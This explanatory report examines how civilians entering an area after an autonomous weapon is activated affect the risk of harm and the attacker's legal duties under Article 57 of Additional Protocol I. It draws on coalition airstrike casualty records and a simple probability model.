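# Civilians entering an engagement area after an autonomous weapon is activated

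## What happens between activating an autonomous weapon and its strike?

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human action once a person has activated it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the Phalanx ship-defence gun, the Patriot air-defence system and Harpy-type drones among weapons that states have fielded for decades and that can, in some conditions, fire without a person approving each shot.

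The time between activation and strike can be seconds or hours, and far longer with a mine. Whoever activates the weapon has judged beforehand, based on the facts at the time, that it will hit a military target and spare civilians. A transient civilian is someone who was not in the target area when the attacker checked it but enters afterwards. Soldiers may also surrender before the strike, or a ceasefire may begin.

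Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) observe in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The working definitions differ little, however. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, gives its definition in a position paper also titled *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, published in October 2025 and reissued in March 2026. The ICRC's definition includes weapons as simple as landmines and does not require artificial intelligence. It excludes missiles that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already picked.

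### From activation to strike

The user starts with a target profile, the stored pattern of sensor readings that triggers a strike. *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper by Richard Moyes for the British non-profit Article 36, gives the landmine as the simplest case. An anti-personnel mine may need only a weight of more than 10 kilograms pressing on a spring. An anti-vehicle mine works the same way, with a threshold of about 150 kilograms. Other weapons respond to the heat shape of an armoured vehicle, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of an incoming missile.

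Two limits apply alongside the profile. The engagement area is where the weapon may search for and strike targets. The active period runs from activation until the weapon strikes, someone switches it off or it disables itself. Kayser and Pletsch (2023) write in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, that some existing weapons require the user to set new limits for each mission, while others offer a few pre-programmed modes. They add that "the user" is several people, since intelligence officers, legal advisers, commanders and operators each make part of the decision.

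Activation is the moment after which the weapon needs no further human action to select and strike a target. It can come after launch, since a drone may fly to its area under ordinary navigation and only then start searching. Once the weapon is activated, its sensors repeatedly take readings, which software (or, in a mine, a spring) compares with a target profile. When a reading matches and the weapon's other settings permit, the weapon strikes. "Strike" here means one application of force; lawyers dispute when an "attack" begins and ends.

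Article 36 explains the user's uncertainty by contrasting autonomous weapons with older ones. An artillery crew applies force to a "where and when", firing a shell at a spot where someone has concluded the enemy is. The user of an autonomous weapon applies force to a "what" by supplying a target profile, and events on the ground determine which object is struck, where and when. The user knows in advance only that something matching the profile may be hit somewhere in the engagement area during the active period.

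A target profile only approximates what its designer had in mind. A weapon that responds to the heat of vehicle engines will detect a farmer's lorry as readily as an armoured vehicle. Tightening the profile reduces the risk of mistaking civilian vehicles for targets, but the weapon then passes over genuine targets whose readings do not fit closely enough.

Users accept this uncertainty because the weapon's main advantage is that it can search for targets whose exact location they don't know. Loitering munitions are flying weapons that circle over an area searching for a target and then dive into it. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) traces the first of them to the need to attack mobile air defences that attackers could locate only to within a region. Such a weapon also keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. But according to Boulanin and colleagues,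 its users decide to use force earlier than they would with traditional weapons, and the decision depends on assumptions about conditions at the moment of the strike.

### A bomb, a ship's gun and a loitering munition

How much it matters that civilians may enter the area after activation depends on the time between activation and strike, and on the last stopping point, the latest moment at which a person or the weapon itself can still prevent or divert a strike.

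A guided bomb is a useful baseline, although it is not an autonomous weapon. The Joint Direct Attack Munition is a tail kit that steers an ordinary bomb to coordinates that people or the aircraft's sensors fixed before release. The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Direct Attack Munition GBU- 31/32/38* gives its accuracy without satellite guidance for free flights of up to 100 seconds, which indicates roughly how long the bomb can take to reach its target. The same fact sheet lists in-flight target updating only as an enhancement under test, so no one can call off the strike once the basic bomb is released.

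Some guided weapons give the crew a little longer to intervene. Pilots and drone operators can "shift cold", which Just Security, an online forum on national security law, describes as redirecting a munition in flight, usually to spare unexpected civilians or friendly forces at the target. The BBC's *How "shift cold" works* reproduces a US Department of Defense account of a case from 9 September 2015. A coalition drone had released its weapon at an Islamic State checkpoint near Shaddadi, in Syria, when a motorcycle approached, and the crew steered the weapon into an empty field. They could do this only because they were still watching the target, could give the weapon a new aim point, and had open ground within reach.

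A ship-defence gun may stand in automatic mode for a long time before anything threatens the ship. Once a missile appears, there is almost no time to react. Kunstmann (2025), in the US Navy article *Close-in Weapons Systems*, describes threats seconds from impact and automated responses faster than human reactions. The Phalanx gun handles the whole engagement itself, from searching for a target to checking whether it is destroyed, and fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). An operator can therefore switch the gun off when conditions around the ship change, but has little chance of judging a single engagement.

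Kayser and Pletsch give three reasons why these guns have nonetheless caused comparatively little concern. The gun stays in one place, its user is beside it and notices changes in the surroundings, and its target profile is simply projectiles in the sky. Few civilian objects resemble an incoming missile. An older U.S. Navy description of Phalanx is consistent with this, since the system kept a person in the loop against small boats and helicopters, where civilians are easier to mistake for targets. However, it engaged other aircraft automatically.

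A loitering munition on an autonomous search has none of these advantages. The Israeli Harpy homes on radar emissions, and its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it "fire and forget" in *HARPY* (2025). IAI states elsewhere that a crew can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. Palladyne AI, a company that markets the weapon, says its missions can last up to nine hours. If nobody can recall it, the launch may be the last point at which anyone can stop the attack, before the search has even begun.

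Bode and Watts find that manufacturers generally advertise loitering munitions as having an operator who approves each strike, follows the weapon over a data link and can call it off. They add that it is unclear whether any force has used the Harpy in its autonomous mode. When an operator controls the strike, a long flight can help civilians because, as the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) explains, circling gives the operator time to decide what to hit and when.

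IAI offers the smaller Mini Harpy with both a fully autonomous mode and a mode that keeps a human in the loop. In the second mode, the operator can stop an attack at any stage of a flight lasting up to two hours, the trade site MilitaryLeak (2019) reported. An observer who sees the aircraft overhead cannot tell which mode it is in.

### Forty minutes over farmland

In a hypothetical case, a loitering munition searches 12 square kilometres of farmland for 40 minutes, looking for an air-defence radar vehicle. The user checked the area before activation and saw no civilians. Twenty-five minutes into the search, a family's car stops beside the radar vehicle.

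If the car had been travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, it could have been more than 20 kilometres away when the user made the check. The whole engagement area, if square, is only about 3.5 kilometres across. During the 100-second fall of a guided bomb, the same car would cover 1.4 kilometres, so the bomb's crew could in principle look at every road from which a car might arrive in time. The munition's user would have had to watch the traffic of an entire district and still guess which drivers were going to stop.

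If the munition now detects the radar, it dives. The weapon has not malfunctioned, because the reading matches the profile and the vehicle is an air-defence radar. Such a radar is a military objective by nature, meaning that it is military in itself, like a tank or a warship, whatever its current use. The family is in danger because their car is within the area of effects, the ground around the strike where blast or fragments can kill, injure or damage.

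A target profile describes what to hit, and many weapons have no means of checking whether anyone else is nearby. A seeker tuned to radar emissions cannot detect a family car parked nearby, so even a perfect profile would lead to the same strike. Better target recognition reduces the number of lorries that a weapon mistakes for tanks, but it does not protect people standing next to a real tank.

To hold fire when bystanders are near, a weapon would need a second set of profiles, for things whose presence should prevent a strike, and a rule for how close they must be to prevent it. Article 36 writes the logic as "Target profile is x, unless the proximity of y or z" and treats the idea as largely hypothetical. Its least contentious example is a ship's missile-defence system that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. Few kinds of protected object are likely to appear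 at sea, and they appear in predictable ways. On farmland, the "y or z" would have to cover people on foot, in cars, under trees and inside barns, and sensors differ greatly in how well they detect people in each of these situations.

### What can change in the meantime

The family's arrival changes who is near the target. In other cases the target itself loses its military character. A soldier becomes hors de combat (out of the fight and protected from attack) through surrender, capture, wounds, sickness or unconsciousness, and the ICRC notes that this can happen within seconds. A civilian truck that an army has requisitioned to carry troops to the front is a military objective only while it does that job, and it looks the same after the army returns it. A radar vehicle's status is much less likely to change, although its crew may still surrender.

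Unlike a car beside the target, which is visible from above, a change in the wider situation may leave no trace there. A ceasefire could take effect 20 minutes into the search, or the aircraft that the radar threatened could turn for home, so that destroying the radar no longer brings any advantage. The radar would still be transmitting and the fields would look the same, so even a weapon with flawless sensors would detect nothing that ruled out the strike. A headquarters would have this information, but it can affect the strike only if someone there connects it with this particular munition and has a working link to it.

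The ICRC expects changes such as civilians entering the engagement area to be more likely when the area is larger, the weapon is active for longer and the surroundings are busier. Users can limit the area and the active period before activation, but they have much less influence over how many people live and travel nearby.

### How armed forces use these weapons today

Most current use differs greatly from the farmland case. According to the ICRC's March 2026 text, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against military objectives by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. They use most of these weapons only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and human operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception, because armies have used them with far fewer restrictions,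 and the harm to civilians led states to adopt specific treaties against them.

This account is plausible but imprecise. The ICRC gives no counts to support "majority" or "almost all", and the source it cites for supervised defensive weapons is a working paper from 2015. The ICRC also has an interest in this account being accepted, because it presents several of the limits it wants in a new treaty as a continuation of what armed forces already do.

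The same text describes a drift towards looser use, with more autonomy, artificial intelligence in targeting, swarms, a wider range of targets and situations, and offensive weapons such as loitering munitions. Manufacturers' brochures also suggest this drift. The Harpy attacks radars, while the newer Mini Harpy, which adds a camera and an infrared sensor, can automatically search for and engage stationary and moving targets "of all types", according to IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025). A brochure is evidence of what a company hopes to sell, but not of how any army uses the product.

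There is less evidence from the battlefield. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions from open sources and examined their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. They conclude that, over time, armed forces appear to have begun using these weapons against people and a wider variety of military objects, including in cities. Most of the models they studied are supposed to have an operator approve each strike, so their findings are more about where such munitions are used than how many select their own targets. They found too little public information to determine how closely operators control the strikes in practice.

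## How often do civilians arrive after a weapon is committed?

No armed force has published figures on civilians who entered an engagement area while an autonomous weapon was active. The best substitute is the record of airstrikes by crewed aircraft and drones, because a bomb or missile in flight is also committed to its strike and the attacker usually films the target until impact. In the US-led air campaign against the Islamic State group (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria, people arrived after the weapon was committed in roughly half of the strikes in which the US military admitted harming civilians. Those strikes account for a smaller share of the deaths, and for well under 1% of all strikes in the campaign.

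### Late arrivals in Iraq and Syria

U.S. Central Command (2016), the American headquarters for the Middle East, reported on 9 November that 24 US strikes over the preceding year may have killed 64 civilians and injured eight. In 13 of them, people entered the target area after the aircraft released its weapon. Those 13 strikes accounted for 24 of the deaths and all eight injuries.

Civilians arrived late in three of the five strikes that U.S. Central Command (2016) described in a release of 15 January. In one, near Haditha, Iraq, a car slowed in front of the target vehicles and a motorcycle passed by two seconds before impact. The strike injured two people.

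Some targets, such as checkpoints, draw traffic towards them. U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases Iraq and Syria civilian casualty assessments* (2016), issued on 22 April, attributes the civilian casualties in four of nine strikes to late arrivals, and two of those four strikes targeted checkpoints or suspected checkpoints. On 28 July, U.S. Central Command (2016) reported a third checkpoint strike, in which a motorcycle appeared after the aircraft had released its weapon. All three harmed late arrivals, and they are the only checkpoint strikes in the six releases counted here.

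Sometimes the target moved towards the civilians instead. On 29 January, U.S. Central Command (2016) reported that a targeted vehicle had veered into oncoming traffic and that two civilians had been injured. In a case from the April release, an ISIS vehicle pulled off the road while the weapons were in flight and stopped near a building where two civilians were standing. The table below leaves out both strikes, which would raise the total from 23 to 25.

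| Release (2016) | Strikes | Strikes with late arrivals | Deaths in those strikes | Injuries in those strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | 5 | 3 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| 22 January | 5 | 0 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| 29 January | 4 | 1 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 8 |
| 22 April | 9 | 4 | 9 of 20 | 4 of 11 |
| 28 July | 6 | 2 | 4 of 14 | 0 of 1 |
| 9 November | 24 | 13 | 24 of 64 | 8 of 8 |
| Total | 53 | 23 | 42 of 113 | 15 of 35 |

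The total may be too low, because most of the other entries give no reason for the harm. U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases results of Iraq and Syria civilian casualty assessments* (22 January 2016) lists a strike on a vehicle that probably injured two people on a motorcycle, but does not specify whether they arrived after launch.

These figures describe strikes that went wrong. CJTF-OIR, the coalition's military command, counted 28,783 strikes across the campaign between August 2014 and December 2017 and judged 220 reports of civilian casualties credible, or about one for every 130 strikes. A strike could include several uses of force, which the command called engagements. In a slightly earlier count, it listed 56,099 engagements and 194 credible reports, a rate of 0.35%. If late arrivals explain half of those reports, they led to acknowledged harm in about 0.17% of engagements, or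 one in 580.

That rate is a minimum for how often people enter the target area, because it leaves out those who entered and were not harmed, and attacks that the crew called off in time. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), a New York Times investigation, describes a strike on an ISIS mortar in Mosul in March 2017. Operators twice aborted the release because civilians had entered the frame. When they finally fired, shrapnel killed a man pushing a cart down the road, and only this third disruption counts in the casualty statistics.

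### The attacker's own account

All of these explanations come from the attacker, and late arrival is a convenient one because if the area was empty when the weapon was released, the decision to release it was sound. Central Command's spokesman said in November 2016 that its personnel had followed the right processes in all 24 strikes. The press releases also cover only the harm that the military accepted. By April 2016, it had rejected 112 of 162 allegations of civilian deaths as not credible, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

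Khan obtained 1,311 of the military's confidential casualty assessments, out of at least 2,866, through freedom of information requests and lawsuits. In more than half of the 216 cases that the military had judged credible, someone entered the frame between firing and impact, which is consistent with the public releases. But these cases accounted for only 10% of the acknowledged casualties, whereas late arrivals account for 37% of the deaths in the table.

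A few very deadly strikes explain much of the difference. A strike that hits late arrivals usually kills or injures one or two people on a road, while a building that collapses on sheltering families can kill a hundred. Secondary explosions, in which a strike sets off munitions or fuel at the target, caused nearly a third of the casualties the military acknowledged. The worst case, a March 2017 attack on two snipers in Mosul that killed more than 100 civilians, came after the 2016 releases.

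The share of cases is also open to doubt. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, a law review article based partly on the same files, observe that late arrivals are the casualties the military is most likely to identify by itself. This is probably because a camera trained on the target records a motorcycle riding into view but not a family indoors. A 2017 U.S. Central Command report includes one such case, reported by the military itself, in which three civilians near Mosul entered the target area after the weapon was released and were injured. Harm to people indoors more often comes to light only if someone on the ground reports it and the military believes them.

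Khan's visits to strike sites support this suspicion. In the military's files, failure to detect civilians who were already there was a factor in a fifth of cases. At the sites Khan visited, it was a factor in 37% of the credible cases and in nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries. The military mistook civilians for fighters in 4% of cases according to its files, compared with 17% at the sites Khan visited. Khan did not visit a random sample, so these percentages may not hold for the whole campaign, but they suggest that the official record overstates late arrivals relative to other causes, because military investigators visited the site in only one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two.

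A single omission can change the proportions considerably. The November release leaves out the bombing of Tokhar, a Syrian hamlet, on 19 July 2016, although the date falls within the period it covers. The military later accepted that between seven and 24 civilians might have died there. Adding 24 deaths would reduce the late arrivals' share of deaths in that release from 38% to 27%. Khan counted more than 120 dead in four houses where villagers were sheltering, and using that count instead would reduce the share to 13%.

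Reporting from the ground differs from the official account of at least one of the 13 late-arrival strikes in the November release. The military reported that two people were injured after entering the target area of a strike near Mosul on 15 June 2016. Airwars, a non-profit organisation that records civilian harm from airstrikes, lists a teacher killed and another person wounded. Khan found five civilians dead and four wounded on a busy street near Mosul University. One of the dead had been at a fruit stand under a tarpaulin, another under the awning of an ice-cream shop, and a father and daughter in a nearby car. Tarpaulins and awnings hide people from an overhead camera, so at least some of the victims had probably been there unseen before the weapon was released. Khan also reports that the two people the military listed as injured appeared in the pre-strike footage, which is hard to reconcile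 with the official explanation.

Planners also make the opposite error, treating residents as passers-by and so expecting an area to empty when it won't. Before a strike in Mosul on 5 March 2016, analysts saw ten children playing near the target, classed them as "transient", meaning passing through, and concluded that bombing at night would reduce the danger. Hathaway and Khan report that one participant in the planning meeting objected, inferring from local customs about where children may play that the children lived in or near the compound. The military later accepted that the strike had killed ten children, while the Times found that it had killed 21 civilians.

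Britain's record shows how selective official acknowledgement can be. The UK had carried out more than 1,600 strikes in this campaign before it first admitted causing a civilian casualty, a motorcyclist who crossed the target area at the last minute, according to the BBC's *Syria war*. An investigation by the Guardian and Airwars later found no trace of the death in the coalition's casualty records or in the databases of Syrian monitors. The death remained the only civilian casualty Britain acknowledged in eight years of bombing. British strikes very likely also harmed people who were already at the target.

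Civilians do sometimes arrive after a weapon is committed. CNA, a US research organisation that works for the military, has analysed about 2,000 incidents from several wars, using operational records and, where available, media and civil society reports. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) call undetected people or vehicles moving into the engagement area "one of the leading causes" of civilian harm in recent US operations. Lewis has questioned the military's accounts before. In a dissenting footnote to a 2018 Pentagon study, Lewis and a colleague warned that US reports probably undercounted cases of mistaken identity.

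CNA's 2023 summary of this research sorts the incidents into 12 pathways to harm. Transient civilians are one pathway, and they come first in its list of problems that artificial intelligence might help with. But CNA doesn't report what share of incidents each pathway accounts for, so "leading" could mean a tenth of cases or a third.

CNA also uses the word "transient" more narrowly than this subject requires, to mean people who move in around the time of the engagement. Lewis and Ilachinski treat separately the civilians who arrive unobserved between the collateral damage estimate (the planners' forecast of civilian harm) and the attack. They describe the estimate as a snapshot, and they found no standard process for checking whether conditions had changed since. Someone may still notice a change before a crewed aircraft releases its weapon. An unsupervised autonomous weapon has no such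 later check, so the two periods become one, and airstrike data on late arrivals cover only its last few seconds.

Some arrivals were foreseeable even within those seconds. Drone operators often zoom in just before firing, which makes it harder to see who is approaching, so a car that "appears" after release may have been just outside the picture. Forces in Afghanistan learned to switch to a wider view before deciding to fire. After a February 2017 strike on a funeral in Mosul harmed two civilians, the military's reviewers recommended an extra surveillance aircraft because both aircraft present had zoomed in on the target. But drones were scarce, and Khan found that the problem continued.

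### How the risk grows with time

The airstrike figures come from weapons that were in flight for no more than a minute or two. They are not direct evidence of what happens during a 25-minute wait, as in the farmland case, but a simple model can indicate the pattern.

Suppose nobody is in the area of effects at activation, and people then enter it an average of twice an hour and stay for an average of ten minutes. Each arrival is independent of the others and equally likely at any moment. The length of stay follows an exponential distribution, so many stays are short and a few are long. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any battlefield.

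Someone who arrived *s* minutes before the strike is still there with probability exp(-*s*/10). Arrivals occur at a rate of 1/30 per minute. Adding up that probability for every possible arrival time since activation gives the average number of people present after *t* minutes, which is (1/3)(1 - exp(-*t*/10)). When arrivals are random in this sense, the chance that nobody is present equals exp(-average number present). The chance that at least one person is there at the strike is therefore:

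1 - exp(-(1/3)(1 - exp(-*t*/10)))

The table gives the result for this arrival rate and for two lower ones, with the average stay held at ten minutes.

| Time since the area was empty | Two arrivals an hour | One arrival an hour | One arrival every five hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 100 seconds | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 minutes | 12% | 6% | 1.3% |
| 25 minutes | 26% | 14% | 3.0% |
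| No limit | 28% | 15% | 3.3% |

With two arrivals an hour, the risk never exceeds 28%, because people eventually leave as often as they arrive. The risk is also 28% for a user who never looked at the area. The first check therefore lowers the risk by the difference between 28% and the current risk. Nearly all of that reduction remains after 30 seconds, but only two percentage points remain after 25 minutes.

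A time limit protects bystanders only if it is short compared with how long people usually stay. Cutting the wait from 25 minutes to 12.5 lowers the risk from 26% to 21%, while halving the number of arrivals instead lowers it to 14%. Fewer arrivals reduce the risk at any length of wait, but below about five minutes, halving the wait helps almost as much as halving the arrivals.

The length of stay also determines how quickly a check goes out of date. If people came once every five hours but stayed for 100 minutes, the ceiling would still be 28%, but the risk after 25 minutes would be 7% instead of 26%. A check stays valid longer in a field where farmers work all morning than at a roadside where drivers stop briefly. A user who doesn't know how long people usually stay can't tell how long a check will remain valid.

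The right-hand column can be compared with the airstrikes. If the coalition's weapons were in flight for about 30 seconds, one arrival every five hours would nearly match the 0.17% of engagements estimated above. At that arrival rate, waiting 25 minutes multiplies the risk by about 19, to one strike in 33. The comparison is rough because crews chose quiet moments to fire, not everyone inside the area of effects gets hurt, and the official figures miss many casualties.

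This model measures time from the last check that could have stopped the strike. For an aircraft crew, that check may come at release, but for a loitering munition that nobody can recall and that cannot detect bystanders, it comes at activation or earlier.

The formula covers a bystander who is present when the weapon strikes something else. The risk has no such ceiling for a civilian who triggers the weapon, by driving over a mine or driving a lorry that matches the target profile. At two arrivals an hour, the chance that at least one person has come after *t* minutes is 1 - exp(-*t*/30), or 57% after 25 minutes and 98% after two hours. If every arrival triggers the weapon, a time limit remains useful well beyond the first few minutes.

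### When people move together

The model fails when people do not arrive independently. Suppose the average remains two people an hour, but they travel in groups of 20, one group every ten hours. The ceiling on the chance of finding anyone there falls from 28% to under 2%, but the average number of people in danger stays the same because a strike that hits anyone now hits about 20 people. A user who looked only at the chance of civilian presence would wrongly conclude that the place had become safer.

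An evacuation also changes the arrival rate. If the rate rises from two people an hour to 60, the chance that someone is present reaches 39% within 30 seconds and 98% within five minutes, even if the area was empty at first. Observing a quiet road for hours beforehand would give no warning of this. Both fighting and orders from the armed groups involved cause such movements. In February 2017, ISIS ordered residents to leave part of west Mosul, and a family driving out stopped at an intersection where other fleeing people had gathered. American forces mistook the car for a car bomb and struck it. Khan found that seven local people died.

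Strikes can also draw people into the area. Lewis and Ilachinski describe cases in Afghanistan in which a second strike harmed people who had come to help after the first, because the attacker's estimate for the second strike was inadequate. The same problem would arise with an autonomous weapon that can strike the same place twice, since the original check is least informative a few minutes after the first hit.

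Whether civilian arrivals at different places are related matters most when many weapons are active at once. If arrivals at ten places are unrelated, a quiet hour at one offsets a busy hour at another, and the total harm stays near its average. But if a single evacuation route passes all ten, an evacuation puts civilians near every weapon on the same afternoon, and the total harm can rise well above its average.

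## What does the law require when circumstances change after activation?

Under the laws of war, an attacker may cause some civilian harm if it is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage and the attacker has taken feasible precautions. A strike is therefore not unlawful merely because a civilian entered the area after the weapon was activated. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that mainly covers wars between states, sets out the precautions. Some of them depend on a person still being able to change or stop the attack when the facts change. Lawyers disagree about how they apply to a weapon that selects its target after its user has finished making decisions.

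### What Article 57 requires, and of whom

Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) point out in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* that this duty is not limited to the duration of a particular attack. It therefore covers mission planning and the search for a target.

Article 57(2)(a) of Additional Protocol I applies to people who "plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. If they expect the harm to be excessive, they must not launch the attack. When states negotiated the treaty, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) reports that most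 states now reject that limit. The British military manual extends the duties to anyone with discretion over how to carry out the attack, including a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative.

Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The article does not specify who must do this.

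Rule 19 in the ICRC's study of customary law contains nearly the same duty, but requires the parties to a conflict only to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack. The ICRC's position paper uses this softer wording for both rules. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations.

The Protocol binds only the states that have joined it, and the United States has not. Customary law, however, binds states whether or not they have joined. It also matters in wars against armed groups such as ISIS, which generally fall outside the Protocol. Schmitt and Thurnher, who both worked at the US Naval War College and oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, accept in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that Article 57's precautions reflect customary law and apply fully to these weapons.

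In the farmland case, the duty to cancel would protect the family whose car stops beside the radar vehicle only if the expected harm to them was excessive compared with the military advantage. The law sets no fixed ratio between the two. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that accepting one civilian death to destroy an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. A commander might accept several deaths to destroy a radar that was keeping friendly aircraft out of a whole region. But if the family would probably drive off within ten minutes and the radar would still be there, the duties to take constant care and minimise harm favour waiting, even if the harm would not be excessive.

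### When does an attack begin and end?

The duty to cancel applies to an "attack", which the Protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary, without specifying when an attack starts or ends. This omission matters a great deal when a weapon searches for targets for 40 minutes, though it hardly matters for a rifle shot.

Boulanin and colleagues describe two ways to identify when an attack starts. One is by when somebody is directly endangered, which could be at activation, when the weapon identifies a possible target, or when it selects one. The other is by the human act that begins the sequence of events. The treaty rules on landmines seem to take this second approach, since they prohibit indiscriminate "use" and define it as any placement of a mine that meets certain criteria.

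The ICRC treats each engagement of a person or object as a separate attack that begins at activation. A weapon that engages five vehicles therefore carries out five attacks, all starting at the same moment. The ICRC reasons that only humans may make the legal assessments and that activation is their last chance to do so.

The United States argued in a 2019 working paper, which Bruun and colleagues at SIPRI quote, that one firing may be only part of an attack and that activation alone might not be an attack. Some of the 27 legal experts at a SIPRI workshop in Stockholm in November 2022 held the opposite view, that "every shot is an attack".

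The table applies the main answers to the farmland case, where the car stops beside the radar vehicle 25 minutes into the search.

| When the attack begins | Position when the car stops | Effect on the duty to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| At activation, with each engagement a separate attack | The attack has been under way for 25 minutes | The duty applies throughout the search |
| When the weapon selects or strikes the target | No attack has begun | There is nothing to cancel until the weapon selects the radar, perhaps seconds before impact |
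| At the start of the mission, which counts as one attack | The attack is under way | The duty applies throughout, but the harm is weighed against the advantage of the whole mission |

The first two answers lead to much the same result for a user who learns about the car and can still stop the munition. Even if no attack has begun, the duty of constant care applies, and a person who expects excessive harm must not let the attack go ahead. The answers differ more for a user who doesn't know about the car. If the attack begins at activation, the user can make the assessment then, as long as it allows for what may happen later. But if the attack begins only with the strike, someone or something must be able to make the assessment 25 minutes later. Sari cites the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik's view that treating each firing as an attack would essentially rule out autonomous weapons.

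Treating the mission as a single attack changes how much civilian harm counts as excessive. Suppose the munition is one of ten sent to disable an air-defence network before a bombing raid. Destroying one radar may bring little advantage by itself, but a great deal if it completes a gap that aircraft can fly through. An attacker that can count this larger advantage can justify more civilian harm before it has to cancel the attack.

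The ICRC accepts part of this reasoning. In its view, an attacker may assess each strike in light of the attack as a whole when the strikes form a concerted effort, for example against a single air-defence system. The attack must be a finite event with defined limits, and the attacker must assess unrelated strikes separately. Without such limits, an attacker could weigh the civilian deaths from one strike against the military advantage of an entire campaign.

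It is also unclear when an attack ends. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that it could end when someone deactivates the weapon, or when the weapon runs out of ammunition or stops searching. They add that it may be hard to tell whether a user has resumed a suspended attack or started a new one. A new attack presumably requires new legal assessments, while a resumed one may not. If the munition broke off because of the car and returned ten minutes later, the user's original check would be 35 minutes old whether the attack counted as new or resumed.

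### Can a user assess a target that the weapon has not yet selected?

According to the ICRC, users must ensure when they activate the weapon that every possible strike will be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it, anywhere in the engagement area and at any time while the weapon is active. They must allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes during that time. The ICRC says this is possible only under strict limits on how and where the weapon operates.

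Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues that nobody can fully verify a target in advance. Verification means gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that this particular object is the one about to be struck. At activation, no particular object has been selected, and knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether an object the sensor later detects is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

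Sari supports this reading with the wording of Article 57, its drafting history and national practice. The Danish and Norwegian manuals, for example, require forces to keep reassessing a target until they attack it, even if it is on an approved target list. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the appeals judges refused to infer from the character of a zone that attacks there were lawful.

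If verification must continue after activation and only humans may make legal assessments, no autonomous weapon could comply with the law. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari therefore argues that the ICRC should drop its claim that machines may never make these assessments. With a weapon like the Harpy, people decide beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, and the weapon completes the verification when it matches a particular signal.

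Sari has the better argument on the text, because the duty to verify applies to "the objectives to be attacked" rather than to a category. The ICRC's approach can still work in practice if the limits are so tight that only a lawful target could match the profile. A missile-defence gun on a warship in open sea comes close to meeting that condition.

For bystanders, however, Sari's reasoning is more demanding than it first appears. Nobody can weigh the expected harm without knowing where the target is and what surrounds it, so according to Sari this duty also arises only after activation, and users are not excused from it. Sari sees three ways to comply:

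- People can make the judgement if the weapon shares its sensor data with them, but this slows it down.
- The weapon can make the judgement itself, although there is near-universal agreement that the rule is among the hardest to apply and that current AI systems are not sophisticated enough.
- The weapon can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which severely limits its usefulness.

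A munition with only a radar seeker and no data link can do none of these things. By this logic, its user would have to avoid using it where civilians might be present, which is close to the restriction the ICRC wants in a new treaty.

Schmitt and Thurnher avoid this difficulty by placing the human judgement earlier. People make the subjective decisions when they program the weapon's limits and when a commander sends it into a particular area, and the weapon later only applies those limits. The legal question is then whether the commander's decision was reasonable. This fits the wording on excessive harm, which concerns the harm an attacker expects, not the harm that occurs.

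They also concede that the longer it has been since a person last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. They give the example of a study of people's daily routines in the target area that is out of date by the time the weapon strikes.

It is unclear how likely the harm must be before a reasonable commander must consider it. In the earlier model, two arrivals an hour gave a 26% chance that someone would be near the target after 25 minutes, and one arrival every five hours gave a 3% chance. A commander could hardly call the 26% risk unforeseeable, but whether the 3% risk is foreseeable is debatable. Bruun and colleagues note that the law sets no required level of reliability or predictability for weapons.

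### To whom must a change "become apparent"?

When drafting the Protocol, the ICRC separated the duties of those who launch an attack from those of the people who plan it. According to Sari, its 1973 commentary explained that earlier observations might prove partly wrong and that circumstances might have changed profoundly since the planning. This suggests the drafters were thinking of someone close to the event, such as a pilot approaching the target. There may be nobody in that position after an autonomous weapon is activated.

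If the change has to become apparent to the person who activated the weapon, a user who leaves after launch will never have to cancel the attack. On a broader reading, it is enough that anyone on the attacker's side knows. If a drone crew working nearby saw the family's car, the attacker would have to do everything feasible to get that information to someone who could stop the munition. Rule 19 favours this reading because it places the duty on the party to the conflict, not on an individual. The broader reading is also compatible with the 2019 US paper, which Bruun and colleagues cite as arguing that armed forces implement their duties to take precautions through "responsible commands", in which people at different levels carry out different parts.

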